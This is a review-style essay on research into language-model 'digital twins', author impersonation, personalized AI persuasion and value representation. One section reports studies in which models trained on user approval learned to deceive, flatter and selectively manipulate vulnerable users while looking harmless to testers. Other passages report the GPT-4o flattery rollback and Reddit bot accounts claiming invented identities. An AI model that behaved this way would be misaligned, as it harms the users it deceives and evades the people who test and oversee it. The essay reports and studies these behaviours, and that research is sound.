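Richer records improve the twins' predictions, but from a very low base. In the Megastudy, the twins explained 0.10% of the variance in deviations with no information about the person, 2.19% with demographic facts, and 4.44% with the full record of hundreds of answers. The full record about doubled the variance explained by demographics, but the accuracy figures of 74.6% and 74.8% barely reflect this improvement.

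Changing the model or the prompt made less difference. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models explained between 2.19% and 3.44% in the Megastudy, all less than the older GPT-4.1. These models date from 2025, so the much stronger models of late 2026 might do better.

Some of the missing information was in the records. Ahn and colleagues trained a ridge regression, a simple statistical model, to predict deviations using the same records. It explained 15.35% in Twin-2K-500, nearly three times as much as the twins. Unlike a language model, which has to infer from general knowledge how a trait such as thriftiness relates to a question, the regression could learn this from other participants' answers to that question. Even so, it explained only a quarter of the 61.2% that is stable, so much of what makes people's answers differ may not be in the records, or may take a more complicated model to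 extract.

Fine-tuning models on people's answers has had mixed results. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, the spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, so the twins looked more like people as a group. But they predicted each person's answers less accurately, and the person-by-item signal they recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points of the variance. That signal fell even more, from 5.7 to 0.5 points, in a lightly fine-tuned model from Toubia and colleagues.

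Park and colleagues had more success by training Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on other participants' interviews, survey answers and responses to the target questions. Its accuracy on new people rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, higher than Claude's. When trained on demographic facts instead of the interviews and surveys, it reached only 62.2%. But a model trained on people's answers to certain questions may not improve on other questions. In the collection of 210 experiments, one fine-tuned model explained 7.57% of the variance in deviations for the experiments in its training data but only 0.73% for new ones, where an untuned GPT-4o-mini explained 1.77%.

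Some researchers hope to use digital twins to survey fewer people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) tested this by reconstructing 12 behavioral experiments from Twin-2K-500. It found that twins can reproduce an experiment's average effect while revealing little about who differs from the average, because randomly swapping the twins' predictions among people would leave that average unchanged. A small human sample lets researchers correct a wrong average, but it can't supply information about individuals that the predictions lack. Newer models and richer records improved some results but didn't reliably reduce the number of people researchers needed.

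### Questions close to what a person has already said

On Twin-2K-500's ten questions about whether participants supported particular policies, the twins recovered about 24% of the person-by-item signal (13.4 of 55.7 percentage points), compared with under 1% (0.4 of 49.7) on 29 questions from other tasks. The records include party and ideology, which are good clues to someone's views on immigration, but much less that bears on how someone will answer a classic probability puzzle.

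Defenders of digital twins can therefore reply that Ahn and colleagues tested them mostly on questions that had little to do with the records, and with older or cheaper models. Park and colleagues gave their twins a better model and more relevant information. On GSS questions with ordered answers, the best of these twins' answers correlated at 0.64 with participants' answers, while participants' own retest correlation was 0.76. Squaring 0.64 and dividing by 0.76 suggests that the twins captured about 54% of the stable variation, compared with 9% in Twin-2K-500. The comparison is rough, because Park and colleagues used a type of correlation that estimates the attitude behind an answer and is usually higher than the ordinary kind. But the choice of statistic probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

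The GSS asks several questions on many of its subjects, and in the main analysis the twins could see a person's answers to neighboring questions. In an earlier test with GPT-4o on 100 participants, twins built from survey answers got 64.3% right when only the target question was missing. When the researchers removed the whole block of questions around it, accuracy fell to 60.2%, about the same as predicting the most common answer for everyone. This is less of a problem with the interviews, but even without the overlapping questions, they contained explicit answers to about one GSS question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. If the model got every explicitly answered question right, that would account for about 4 of the 10 percentage points by which interview twins beat the most common answer.

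Predicting someone's answers from related remarks is legitimate. A friend who predicts the nurse's vote on a strike from her complaints about the rota does the same. One interview participant mentioned being enrolled in school, from which the model could infer that the person probably had no supervisor at work. Such inferences are useful, and a company with relevant records might need only inferences like this. But the GSS results don't establish that a two-hour interview gives a model an understanding of someone that extends to unrelated questions.

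Other 2026 studies fit this explanation. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey with more than 900 answers per person in a single year. They tested three open models on 183 held-out questions and got a best accuracy of 78.8% and a best correlation across people of 0.59, three times the Megastudy's average. The panel covers topics such as work, family and household equipment, where one answer often implies another. Giving the model a person's raw answers worked better than a written summary.

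In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built twins of Dutch panel members from answers given before 2023 and tested them on the same people's later answers. For questions from the panel's regular surveys, GPT-5.4 was right 47.8% of the time with no personal information, 50.7% with background facts, and 53.1% when it also had a profile of the person and the earlier answers most similar in meaning to the target questions. The twins were most accurate on questions that most people answer alike and for people with common patterns of answers. They were least accurate for unusual people, for whom a personal simulation would add the most.

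Choosing the right evidence can matter more than having a lot of it. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) predicted whether people in Twin-2K-500 would buy various products at given prices. An automated search found two useful traits, restraint in spending and a taste for distinctive brands, and measured them with seven survey questions. Given these traits and a rule for applying them, GPT-5.4 nano was right 62.3% of the time, up from 57.3% when given the person's whole survey history. Larger models given the whole history did not reliably beat GPT-5.4 nano with either input. Participants matched their own earlier answers 85% of the time, so even the better result was much closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to people's own consistency. The test covered only 30 people and 20 products.

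Relevant opinions may not be enough to predict behavior. In the economic games, the twins given interviews and surveys had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than predicting the average choice for everyone, which had an error of 0.28. When participants retook the games, their choices differed from their earlier ones by an average of 0.21. The twins' choices were too close to the ones that earn the most money. The twins in Twin-2K-500 were also too rational. In one task, all of them chose the strategy with the best odds, while only about 30% of people did. Another task offered a vaccine with a 5% risk of death to protect against a flu with a 10% risk of death. About 45% of people refused it, but only 4% of the twins did. More personal information doesn't seem to stop twins from reasoning better than the people they copy, which makes them less accurate.

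### Imitating someone's prose

A model could also copy a person's way of writing. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) had six models from late 2025 imitate 100 Amazon reviewers. They gave each model three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in all, and asked for a new review of a different type of product. A program trained to recognize authors then converted the real and imitated reviews into embeddings. An imitation counted as a success if it was as close to the person's real reviews as two texts by the same person usually are.

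| Model | Successful imitations | Sentences copied exactly, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% | 743 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% | 11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% | 38 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 34 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0% | 13 |

Gemini copied sentences from the reviewers' own writing, which made it appear to be by far the best mimic. Its 200 reviews from the simple prompt contained an average of nearly four copied sentences each. In one, it repeated a reviewer's complaint about a Proctor-Silex appliance almost word for word, replacing the brand name with "the off-brand torture device". A longer prompt that forbade copying only reduced the number of copied sentences to 690. The reviewers repeat themselves too, but a comparison of three reviews by each person with three others by the same person found only 58 identical sentences.

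Most of the other models instead repeated a reviewer's phrases less often than the reviewer did, so they left out stock expressions that are part of a person's style. They also had their own writing habits. A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs could tell the six models and the humans apart 87% of the time, and common contractions such as "I've" and "it's" were among its best clues. Reviewers were easier to imitate if their style was consistent, but not if it was distinctive.

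These tests used the most consistent reviewers in the collection, which should have made imitation easier. But the prompts were simple, because Gupta and Ishihara wanted to know what an ordinary fraudster could do. They cite a 2025 study by Alperin and colleagues in which more elaborate attacks fooled authorship checks up to 78% of the time. Neither result shows whether a human reader would be fooled.

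A model may be able to imitate people without any writing samples if it learned about them in training. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and the forum where each person posted, and had it write two comments in each person's style. They then asked the same model who had written the comments.

| Accounts | Number | Model named the target from at least one imitation |
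|---|---|---|
| Familiar to the model, and identified from real comments | 166 | 45% |
| Familiar, but not identified | 219 | 4% |
| Not familiar, but identified | 31 | 16% |
| Neither | 149 | 0% |

Opus 5.5 evidently remembers enough about some people that, given only a username, it can write text that it later attributes to them. But the same model both writes the text and judges it. If it associates a user with a certain programming language, for example, it could write a comment about that language and then attribute it to the user because of the same association, even though the user's friends might not find the comment convincing. A fairer test would have people who know the user's comments pick out the fakes, or would at least use a different company's model as the judge.

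### Recognizing, sounding like and answering like someone

A model can name a writer and still imitate that writer badly. It can recognize someone from a few unusual features if it remembers whose they are, but to imitate that person it also has to get the ordinary features right, use the unusual ones about as often as the writer does, and suppress its own habits. If the nurse writes "whilst" now and then, one "whilst" helps identify her, but an imitation with the word in every paragraph would look like a parody. A single habit that she doesn't have can also give the imitation away.

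Answering questions as a particular person would depends on what she thinks and hardly at all on how she writes. When Park and colleagues replaced their interview transcripts with bullet-point summaries, which removed most of the participants' wording, accuracy on the General Social Survey fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. A nurse's punctuation could identify her among thousands of colleagues without helping to predict whether she would accept longer shifts. Her answers to a multiple-choice survey might predict her opinions well, even though they contain none of her writing to imitate.

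An impersonator may need only one of these abilities. Recognition helps an attacker find out who runs an anonymous account, and perhaps collect more of that person's writing, but it doesn't produce a fake message. Sounding roughly right may be enough for a short email that asks a colleague for a password. Copying sentences from the person's old messages doesn't weaken such an email, because the sentences are authentic and the colleague is unlikely to search for the originals. A forensic examiner who has the originals could easily spot the reuse.

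Once the victim starts asking questions, the impersonator also needs to answer as the person would. A twin with the nurse's messages could probably say what she thinks of the new rota. On subjects she has never mentioned, it would tend to answer as a typical nurse would, which might satisfy a stranger but could alert her sister. Survey scores don't show how long such a deception would last. *Identity from the Outside* notes that the tests by Park and colleagues compared recorded answers and did not put the twins into live conversation with judges or with anyone close to the person.

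## Persuasion experiments with and without personal information

Suppose a campaign against hospital strikes has a chatbot argue with the nurse, and after ten minutes she agrees with it a little more than before. The chatbot may have persuaded her because it knew that she works nights and has a small child, or it may have used arguments that would have worked on anyone. We can't tell which from her change of mind, or even from the average change among a thousand nurses, because a model could shift everyone's views by ten points using the same arguments for all of them.

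To find out what personal details add, researchers have to keep the model and the topic the same and decide at random which conversations the model gets details for:

effect of personal details = average final attitude with them − average final attitude without them

Without random assignment, the two groups could differ in other ways. For example, people who choose to share their chat history with a company may trust chatbots more, and so change their minds more easily regardless of what the chatbot knows about them.

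Many persuasion studies don't compare messages written with and without personal information. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), participants gave their age, gender, education, ethnicity, employment and political orientation, and described a value that mattered to them. All the persuasive texts drew on these profiles, and only the control group read unpersonalized texts, which were neutral. The study can therefore compare models, but it can't show whether the profiles made the texts more persuasive.

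### Experiments that favor tailoring

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages for people with particular psychological profiles, such as a high score on one of the Big Five traits. The short prompts only named or described the trait. Across seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total, messages matched to the reader's profile were significantly more influential than messages that weren't personalized.

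Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, took ten political ads that had run on Facebook in Britain and used a language model to score how much the text of each would appeal to people high in openness. Then 440 people, and 804 more in a repeat of the study, rated the ads and filled in an openness questionnaire. The closer an ad's score was to the reader's, the more persuasive the reader found it. The model inferred openness only from the text of the ads, and the readers' own scores came from the questionnaire.

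Both studies relied heavily on how persuasive people found a message, which isn't the same as whether it persuaded them. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats the two as separate outcomes and describes experiments on charitable giving that support the distinction. Changing a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy, but had no consistent effect on their donations.

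In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 and measured changes in their agreement with the position being debated. They randomly chose whether the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than a human without them in 64.4% of the pairs where the two weren't equally persuasive. Its odds of being more persuasive were 81% above even, with a margin of error from 26% to 161%.

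The 81% compares GPT-4 given personal details with human opponents, so it combines the effect of the details with the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a person. *Successive Training Stages* misleadingly gives it as the gain over a persuader without personal data. Without the details, GPT-4's lead over humans was smaller and not statistically significant. This suggests that the details helped, but it doesn't establish that they did, because a significant result and a nonsignificant one can differ by chance, especially with 900 people spread over 12 conditions.

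### Larger experiments find little gain

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, ran a bigger test with 8,587 people. During the survey, they inserted each participant's demographic and political details into GPT-4's prompt, and GPT-4 wrote that person a message on one of four political issues. The messages changed people's minds, but the tailored ones were not statistically more persuasive than those written without the details. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that on controversial American issues, neither customizing a message nor letting people discuss it with the model was clearly more persuasive than one generic message.

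Teeny and Matz, two of the researchers behind the positive results, warned against treating the 2024 experiment as proof that AI can't personalize persuasion. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed. They had tested one model and one way of prompting it. They expected later models to gain more from personal details.

The largest test came a year later. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, who rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The researchers tried three ways of using personal details:

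- In the first study, they added the person's initial rating, and the person's written explanation of it, to the model's prompt.
- In the second, they fine-tuned models on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with the rating, the explanation and nine other details, including age, education, ideology, party and trust in AI.
- In the second and third, they trained a separate model, called a reward model, to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, it picked the most promising of 12 or 20 candidate replies, and the researchers decided at random whether it saw the person's details.

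With all three methods combined, personal details added 0.43 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.22 to 0.64. No single method added more than 1 point. The average persuasive condition moved people by 9.4 points, so the details accounted for about a twentieth of the effect.

| Change | Added persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal details | 0.43 |
| Ten times more computing power in training (estimated from a trend) | 1.59 |
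| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Picking replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.32 |
| Conversation instead of a written message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |

The rows come from different models and comparisons, so small gaps between them don't mean much, but personal details come last by a wide margin.

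These results are more consistent than they look. An effect of 0.43 points is real but tiny, and the 2024 experiment, with about a ninth as many participants, probably would not have detected it. Small studies that reach statistical significance tend to overestimate an effect, because only a large estimate can be significant in a small sample. That could explain some of the gap between Salvi's result and the later ones, though tailoring may also help more in live debates with assigned sides than in a chat about policy.

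The reward model is the most informative of the three methods. Matz and colleagues had to assume that a message written for extraverts would suit extraverts. The reward model learned from tens of thousands of conversations which replies had worked, and could use any pattern linking replies to people. Adding information about the person still improved it very little.

A model without the personal details can still adapt to what the person types, which leaves an important gap in this evidence. If the nurse says that she can't afford to lose a day's pay, the model will probably talk about pay whether or not it has been told her occupation. The probing experiments also showed that models form impressions of users without being asked to. The 0.43 points therefore measure the value of giving a model information about someone in advance. The value of everything a model infers about a person during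 a conversation could be larger, but measuring it would require a model that somehow didn't adapt to the person at all.

### Why knowing the person may add so little

Tailoring can help only if different arguments work best on different people. Suppose a general argument moves nurses by 10 points, while an argument suited to a nurse's personality moves her by 12 and one suited to the opposite personality moves her by 8. A campaign that knew every nurse's personality would gain 2 points over the general argument by tailoring.

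If it had to infer personality from writing, and was right 60% of the time, the average would be:

0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 8 = 10.4

So four-fifths of the gain would disappear. Participants in most of these experiments supplied their own details, which were presumably accurate. The gain should be smaller still at the accuracy typical of personality inferences from Facebook posts.

A badly matched appeal may also persuade less than a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared appeals for donations that fitted the reader, appeals that fitted someone else, and generic ones. The appeals written for the wrong person consistently did worst. The well-matched ones raised more than the generic ones in one study but not in the other. If a badly matched argument moved our nurses by 7 points instead of 8, the average above would fall to 10, and the campaign would do no better than if it sent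 everyone the general argument.

A study can also exaggerate the benefit of tailoring by comparing matched messages with mismatched ones. In this example, that comparison gives a gap of 4 or 5 points, but tailoring could improve on a decent generic message by at most 2.

A persuader might gain more from knowing what someone thinks about the topic than from knowing their age or personality. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, and then had GPT-4 or GPT-5.2 argue against it. Across two experiments with 2,193 people, they removed possible causes of the drop in belief one at a time. Belief fell about as much when they told people that the AI would try to change their minds, when they halved the length of its replies, and when they replaced the conversation with a single message.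 Only forbidding the model to use evidence and reasoning made it much less effective.

The researchers call these dialogues personalized because the model answered each person's own reasons. But no condition used a standard rebuttal of the same theory, so the experiments show that evidence matters but not how much the tailoring matters. Tailoring plausibly matters more here than in politics, because someone whose belief in an obscure theory rests on one photograph needs an answer about that photograph. Arguments about taxes or immigration are familiar enough that a model can anticipate most of them. In the first study of *Levers*, even giving the model people's own explanations of their political views added less than a point.

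Personal details can also help a campaign choose whom to talk to, which these experiments don't count as personalization. In *Levers*, conversations moved participants by 9.4 points on average, but moved those who initially disagreed by 15.2 points, partly because people who already agree have less room to move up the scale. Still, that difference is more than ten times the gain from tailoring, and a campaign needs only a rough guess at which side someone is on to use it. Language models can often guess an American's party from debates or Reddit comments, so people's writing could be more useful for deciding whom to target than for choosing which arguments to use.

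None of these experiments gave a model a long record of someone's own writing and randomly withheld it from a comparison group. A few demographic facts and a paragraph of explanation reveal much less about a person than a year of private chats. The digital twins improved considerably when they received interviews instead of demographic facts, and tailored persuasion might also improve with richer information.

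### Beating experts without knowing the audience

AI persuasion got much more attention in 2026 because it had become so strong overall. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Models changed opinions on British policy by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. Claude Opus 4.6 also raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity.

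The experiment randomly assigned people to a human or AI persuader, but didn't vary what the persuader knew about them. It therefore provides no direct evidence about whether personalization makes persuasion more effective, and citing it as evidence that AI can exploit individual weaknesses would be a mistake.

The study also points indirectly to another explanation. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of human messages, they made about 12 and lost their lead over debaters who had received extra coaching. One possible reason, which the researchers raise but can't separate from others, is that more claims give a person more chances to meet an argument that suits them. If each claim had a 5% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one such argument would be 46% with 12 claims and 85% with 37, so a persuader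 making 37 claims would have less need to know in advance which argument will work.

In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied more on facts. But the persuaders chose their own approach, so the ones who favored facts may have differed in skill.

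In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during everyday chatbot use by randomly assigning 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

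Every version of the covert chatbot used one fact about each person, the view it was supposed to oppose, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of that fact. It does show that two months of access to someone isn't enough to persuade them if the subject seldom comes up or the chatbot can't press the point. A company with an excellent profile of the nurse would face the same obstacle if she only asked for help with emails.

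*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) goes further and argues that there is no evidence of persuasive AI working in the real world, despite the results in studies. The essay also cites a 2025 meta-analysis, but the seven studies it pooled compared AI with human persuaders, so it also can't show whether personal details help.

### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

One experiment did use traits that models had inferred from people's writing, and its subjects didn't know they were taking part. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to comments that change their minds.

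*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the method and analyzes the 1,532 comments that Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to release. The experiment had three conditions. In the generic condition, a model argued against the post. In the personalized condition, other models first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their history. In the third, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas. In every condition, the system generated 16 candidate replies and a language model chose one through a tournament.

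The researchers' draft paper, which they later withdrew, reported that comments personalized using inferred traits won a delta 18% of the time and generic ones 17%. The rate was 9% for the fine-tuned model and about 3% for ordinary human commenters. The gap between personalized and generic comments was therefore one percentage point, and if the comments were divided about evenly among the conditions, chance alone could easily produce a gap of four points in either direction. The results are consistent with a small benefit from personalization or none, but they are evidence against a large one.

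Several features of the experiment could have hidden a benefit from using personal information. Nobody checked whether the guesses about the posters were right. The generic comments also answered the argument in the post, so they were already adapted to what the person had said. People who post on this forum ask for counterarguments, which may make a good generic argument unusually effective.

The public archive can't resolve this because it doesn't identify which condition each comment came from. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 46% of the comments referred to some identity or group, but many of these referred to groups in general, such as teenagers or Europeans, so the figure doesn't measure how often the models used what they had inferred about a particular poster. In 43% of comments, the AI claimed an identity of its own, such as a profession or personal experience it didn't have.

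Users and moderators objected to the hidden automation, the invented identities and the profiling of people who hadn't consented. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and Reddit banned the accounts. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. The researchers, who have remained anonymous, replied that they had checked each comment for harm before posting it, and that telling people about the study would have made it impossible. They apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments but argued that the subject's importance justified it.

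That reply addresses the danger of harmful comments better than it addresses the profiling. Checking that a comment is polite doesn't protect a person whose ethnicity and politics a program has guessed from years of posts. The profiling is also dangerous whether or not it made the comments more persuasive.

### How training can find the users who are easy to manipulate

In all these experiments, someone set out to change people's minds. A model trained to earn users' approval could also learn to manipulate them without anyone intending it. Many chatbots let people rate an answer with a thumbs up or down, and developers can use those ratings as a reward in training. An answer that flatters or misleads someone may earn a higher rating than an honest one.

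Manipulation that most people dislike would be a losing strategy if the model used it on everyone. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable to it. Manipulating a vulnerable user gains *g* in approval, and trying it on anyone else costs *c*. The average change in reward is then:

manipulating everyone: 0.02*g* − 0.98*c*

manipulating only the users it picks out: 0.02*rg* − 0.98*fc*

*r* is the share of vulnerable users that the model picks out, and *f* is the share of other users that it picks out by mistake. If *g* and *c* are equal, manipulating everyone loses approval, but manipulating only the users the model picks out gains approval whenever *f* is less than 1/49 of *r*. A model that recognized 80% of vulnerable users could misjudge up to about 1.6% of the rest and still gain approval. Training on approval therefore rewards a model for identifying vulnerable users as well as for manipulating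 them.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users in ordinary settings, such as booking travel and therapy-like conversations. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to earn their approval. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with the others. Further safety training and using other models to filter out bad answers helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others.

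Selective manipulation is hard to catch. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a tester who tries the model with 20 randomly chosen users has a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of including none of them, in which case the model will look harmless. Average approval ratings won't reveal the manipulation either, because they go up.

The researchers simulated the users in these experiments and decided what made them vulnerable and how they would rate manipulation. Real vulnerable people could be much harder to spot. A model that judged susceptibility as poorly as models judge personality from Facebook posts would make far too many mistakes to meet the 1.6% limit. But some people say outright that they are lonely, ill or relying on the chatbot for decisions, so a model could recognize them without subtle inference.

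A milder version of the problem appeared in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively flattering. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and down, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. This is good evidence that training on user approval can push a widely used model toward telling people what they want to hear, but not that the model targeted particular users, since users in general noticed the flattery.

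The reward model in *Levers* offers a partial test with real people. It learned to predict changes of belief, so it could have learned which arguments persuade which people. Using it made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of their claims that were accurate by 2.2 points, although nobody had asked for false claims. Giving it personal details never added more than a point to persuasion. This suggests that a reward for persuasion can lower accuracy for everyone before it produces much exploitation of individuals. However, this reward model could only choose among replies that another model had written, whereas the models in the simulations learned to write differently for the few users who would reward it.

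## Whether a model can represent a person's values

The claim that a language model represents someone's values can mean three things. The model may predict what the person would say, predict what they would endorse after thinking it over, or act for them with authority they have given it.

Suppose the nurse from earlier examples is trying to give up online betting. Two years of her messages are full of odds and weekend matches, and she has mentioned only twice that she wants to stop. A model trained on the messages correctly predicts that she'll say yes when a friend suggests a bet on Saturday. If that model also managed her bank account and placed the bet for her, it would be helping her continue a habit she is trying to break. A better model might infer from the two remarks that, on reflection, she would want her betting account closed, but it would still need her authorization to close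 it.

More messages might not help, and could make the model more confident about Saturday. This is because how often someone writes about a subject reflects how much it occupies them, and they may not approve of it.

Most experiments test only whether a model can predict what people say or choose, since researchers can check that against a real answer. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) comes closer to testing what people would endorse. The researchers gave a model the issue preferences of German survey respondents and asked which party each person should vote for. They scored both the advice and the person's actual vote by how well the party fit those preferences, so a real vote could count as a poor choice. But a person may reject the best-fitting party because they distrust its leader, which a list of issue preferences doesn't capture.

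### Votes, verdicts and preferred answers

In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model predict how Americans voted in three presidential elections. For 2020, each model correctly predicted the votes of about 85% of 5,141 people. But the sample included only people who voted for one of the two main candidates, and each profile stated the person's ideology, which is enough to guess most American votes.

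Choices between policies are harder to guess. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes an experiment, first published in 2024, in which 267 Brazilians chose between pairs of proposals from the two main presidential candidates' programs. Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues fine-tuned six models on half the participants and tested them on the other half. The best model was right 77% of the time. When left-wing participants chose between a proposal from Lula's program and one from outside it, every model was right at least 80% of the time. On the same choices, a rule that people always pick their own candidate's proposals was right 71% of the time.

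That is a real gain over the party-line rule, but it doesn't show insight into individuals. The models received only each test participant's demographics and political orientation, so two people with the same details would get the same predictions. The models could also have learned which proposals were popular, which the party-line rule ignores. Always predicting the majority's choice for each pair would be a harder baseline to beat.

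Always predicting the more common verdict can be a very accurate baseline for moral judgments. *SOLAR* (2025) predicts whether particular Reddit users would find someone's behavior acceptable. Two of the users answered "unacceptable" less than 8% of the time, so always predicting "acceptable" would match their verdicts more than 92% of the time. The paper therefore scores predictions with a version of F1 that gives both verdicts equal weight.

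Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, built the comparison with general opinion into their measure. A model read some of a person's ratings, for example of political statements or offensive comments, and wrote a short description of values that might explain them. Another model, trained on other people's ratings, used this value profile to predict the person's remaining ratings. The researchers then calculated:

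information in the profile = average penalty without it − average penalty with it

The penalty is logarithmic, as in the encyclopedia example. Without a profile, the predicting model can learn only how people in general rate each item, so a profile's information is whatever it adds to that. The profiles kept more than 70% of the information in the ratings they summarized. They also predicted better than demographic facts on four of five datasets. The exception was a political survey, where party affiliation was a strong clue. On two of the four largest datasets, however, assigning each person one of eight shared profiles worked about as well as writing a separate profile for each person, which suggests that the individual profiles there mostly captured what type of person someone was.

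Developers could use such predictions in a personalized reward model, which scores possible answers by how much a particular user would like them. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best general-purpose model stayed below 76% accuracy in every subject area. Models given no information about the user also beat chance, probably because individual tastes overlap with common ones. Specialized training helps a little. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports average gains of 2% to 3% over the previous best method.

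A model may have information about someone's values and still give advice that doesn't reflect them. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) took the value questionnaires of 152 real people and had a small Llama model advise them on invented dilemmas. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each answer expressed the values at stake, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the person's priorities.

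| What the model received | Rank correlation with the person's values |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.13 |
| Demographic facts | 0.13 |
| Full value profile | 0.29 |
| The most relevant values only | 0.37 |
| The most relevant values, plus fine-tuning | 0.52 |

Human readers noticed less of a difference. They rated the targeted values 0.19 points higher on a six-point scale when the prompt named the most relevant values than when the model knew nothing about the person. All the methods worked worst for people who most valued power, status and achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the model's training to be cautious and considerate works against these values.

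### Standing in for someone in a group

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) used discussions among 2,290 people in Britain, divided into groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion on a political question, and a language model acting as mediator drafted a statement the group might agree on. Each person then criticized the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers fine-tuned models to write a particular person's critique, given that person's opinion and the draft.

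They argue that a representative doesn't need to use the person's words, as long as the decision turns out equally well for the people represented:

error = difference between the expected payoff with people's own contributions and with the stand-ins' contributions

Another model scored the revised statement by estimating how much each person would agree with it. Scores fell little or not at all when fine-tuned models wrote critiques in place of people, even when they replaced the whole group. Models without the fine-tuning did clearly worse.

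This definition sensibly ignores differences in style, but it also ignores any objection that wouldn't have changed the outcome. The mediator tended to disregard critiques that were very different from the others. Suppose the nurse is the only one of five people to object that longer shifts would leave her without childcare, and the mediator drops her point. A stand-in that wrote "I agree" would lead to the same statement and count as a perfect representative, even though it never raised her objection.

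In a similar example from Jarrett and colleagues, a participant warned that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad. The smaller fine-tuned model agreed with the draft, while the larger one repeated the warning. The researchers acknowledge that only human endorsement can properly establish whether a representative is faithful, and they intend their representatives to be used in simulations, not to replace people in real decisions.

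### Patients who can no longer answer

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want artificial feeding to continue. In many countries, relatives in this position are supposed to use substituted judgment, which means choosing as the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a question about what the patient would have decided, which is the only part a model could help with, and a moral claim that others should follow that decision.

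Relatives are often bad at predicting which treatment a patient would want. Earp and colleagues cite research in which relatives did only slightly better than chance when it was unclear which treatment was medically best. Annette Rid and David Wendler had earlier proposed predicting a patient's wishes from surveys of demographically similar people. Critics replied that even accurate predictions of this kind would fail to respect the patient's autonomy. They argued that what most women of a patient's age would choose is the wrong kind of reason for deciding whether she lives.

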